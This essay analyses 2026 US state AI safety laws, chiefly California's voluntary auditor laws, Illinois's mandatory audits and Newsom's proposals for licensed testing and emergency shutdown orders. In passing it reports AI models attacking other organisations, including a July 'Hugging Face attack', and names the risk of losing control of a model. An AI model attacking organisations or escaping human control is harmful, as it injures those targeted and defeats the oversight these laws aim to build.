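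California's two AI auditor laws of September 2026 do not appear to require companies to have audits. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", bodies that can assess AI models and systems for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes no duty to have audits, despite its headline. In November, Newsom's experts recommended that the state make independent testing compulsory, which would have been unnecessary if SB 813 had already done so.

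| Law | What it requires | Independent audits of developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework; all frontier developers publish transparency reports and report critical incidents within 15 days | None |
| RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | Large developers publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Developers publish a safety framework and report incidents | Compulsory every year from 2028 |
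| SB 813 (California, 2026) | The state sets up a framework for verification organisations | Voluntary |
| AB 1405 (California, 2026) | The state keeps a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for them | Voluntary |

A company that passes a voluntary audit has some evidence that it took care, which may help it with customers or in court. The laws may also help the young auditing industry grow.

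But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reports. Registration and standards reduce this problem but don't remove it while the developer can switch auditors.

### Newsom's proposals of November 2026

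Newsom went much further two months after signing the auditor laws. The Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 16 November, the day Bonta sued OpenAI, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom presented it two days later in Washington. It proposes that

- the state set baseline safety standards for large developers;
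- licensed independent bodies test models throughout training and use, and give regulators their full findings;
- developers report critical safety incidents within 48 hours;
- officials be able to order an immediate shutdown if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control;
- the state be able to limit the use of AI to design new AI models.

The shutdown order would take effect at once, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state might assign auditors itself to stop companies from choosing friendly ones. None of this is law, and the Legislature would have to pass it.

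Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich as the four outside experts who advised on the report. None of them led the group whose work preceded SB 53.

SB 1047 included both audits and the ability to shut a model down, so CalMatters described Newsom's interest in them as a "change of tune". That is fair in general, but his veto message had not objected to either. The proposals also go beyond SB 1047 in some respects. That bill let developers choose their own safeguards and would have required the state to get a court order, whereas the new plan lets officials act before going to court.

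### What had changed since 2025

The Hugging Face attack is the obvious explanation for the return of audits, and it probably explains much of what happened in California. Newsom had asked for evidence of demonstrable risks in 2024, and by September 2026 there were publicly documented cases of models attacking other organisations. His order named the attack, as one would expect if he had meant what he said about evidence.

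The July attack cannot easily explain Illinois's audit requirement. Illinois legislators normally finish their spring session by 31 May, so they had probably settled the requirement before the attack, though the attack may have made the governor more willing to sign.

Location may have mattered more in Illinois. Few frontier developers are based there, so the state risked fewer jobs and less tax revenue by upsetting them. Newsom governed a state where most of the leading companies were based. This fits the view that California removed audits from SB 53 because the AI industry was unusually influential there.

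But California depended even more on AI in 2026. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital linked to the industry that year, half of it connected to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to budget projections, the money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. Newsom nevertheless proposed compulsory testing and emergency shutdowns, in the same week that the attorney general sued one of the two companies. If fear of losing the industry had decided the matter, he should have become more cautious about regulating it.

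Public pressure had also grown by then. In August Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In September Bonta and attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate large AI developers. Newsom is a likely presidential candidate, and CalMatters reports that he was responding to growing public alarm. This pressure is hard to separate from the incidents that caused most of it.

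Newsom also risked less by making these proposals than he would have by signing a bill. He leaves office in January 2027, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably have to decide on any bill that results. The proposals are therefore weaker evidence of what Newsom was prepared to impose on the industry than the two auditor laws, and even those laws do not require any developer to hire an auditor.

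Anthropic and OpenAI backed the auditor bills, even though opposition had earlier removed audits from SB 53. The companies may well have become more willing to accept outside checks after a summer of embarrassing incidents, but their support for SB 813 isn't good evidence of it, because a company gives up little by supporting an audit it can decline. In response to the November proposals, Cuéllar said Anthropic was encouraged to see progress on independent evaluation and would keep working with California's leaders, but the statement CalMatters quotes doesn't endorse compulsory audits.

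The strength of the duties therefore still explains much of which rules become law. New York dropped its ban on risky releases before Hochul signed the bill, and California's new laws leave audits optional. None of the five laws contains such a ban or SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. Only Illinois requires audits, which shows that opposition to them did not stop every state, and it gives companies until 2028 to prepare.

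The Legislature can take up Newsom's proposals when it returns on 7 December. Wiener won't be there to write the bill, because voters have elected him to Pelosi's seat in Congress, where he has promised to introduce AI safety legislation. Becerra said he would move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". He did not mention audits in the statement quoted by CalMatters.
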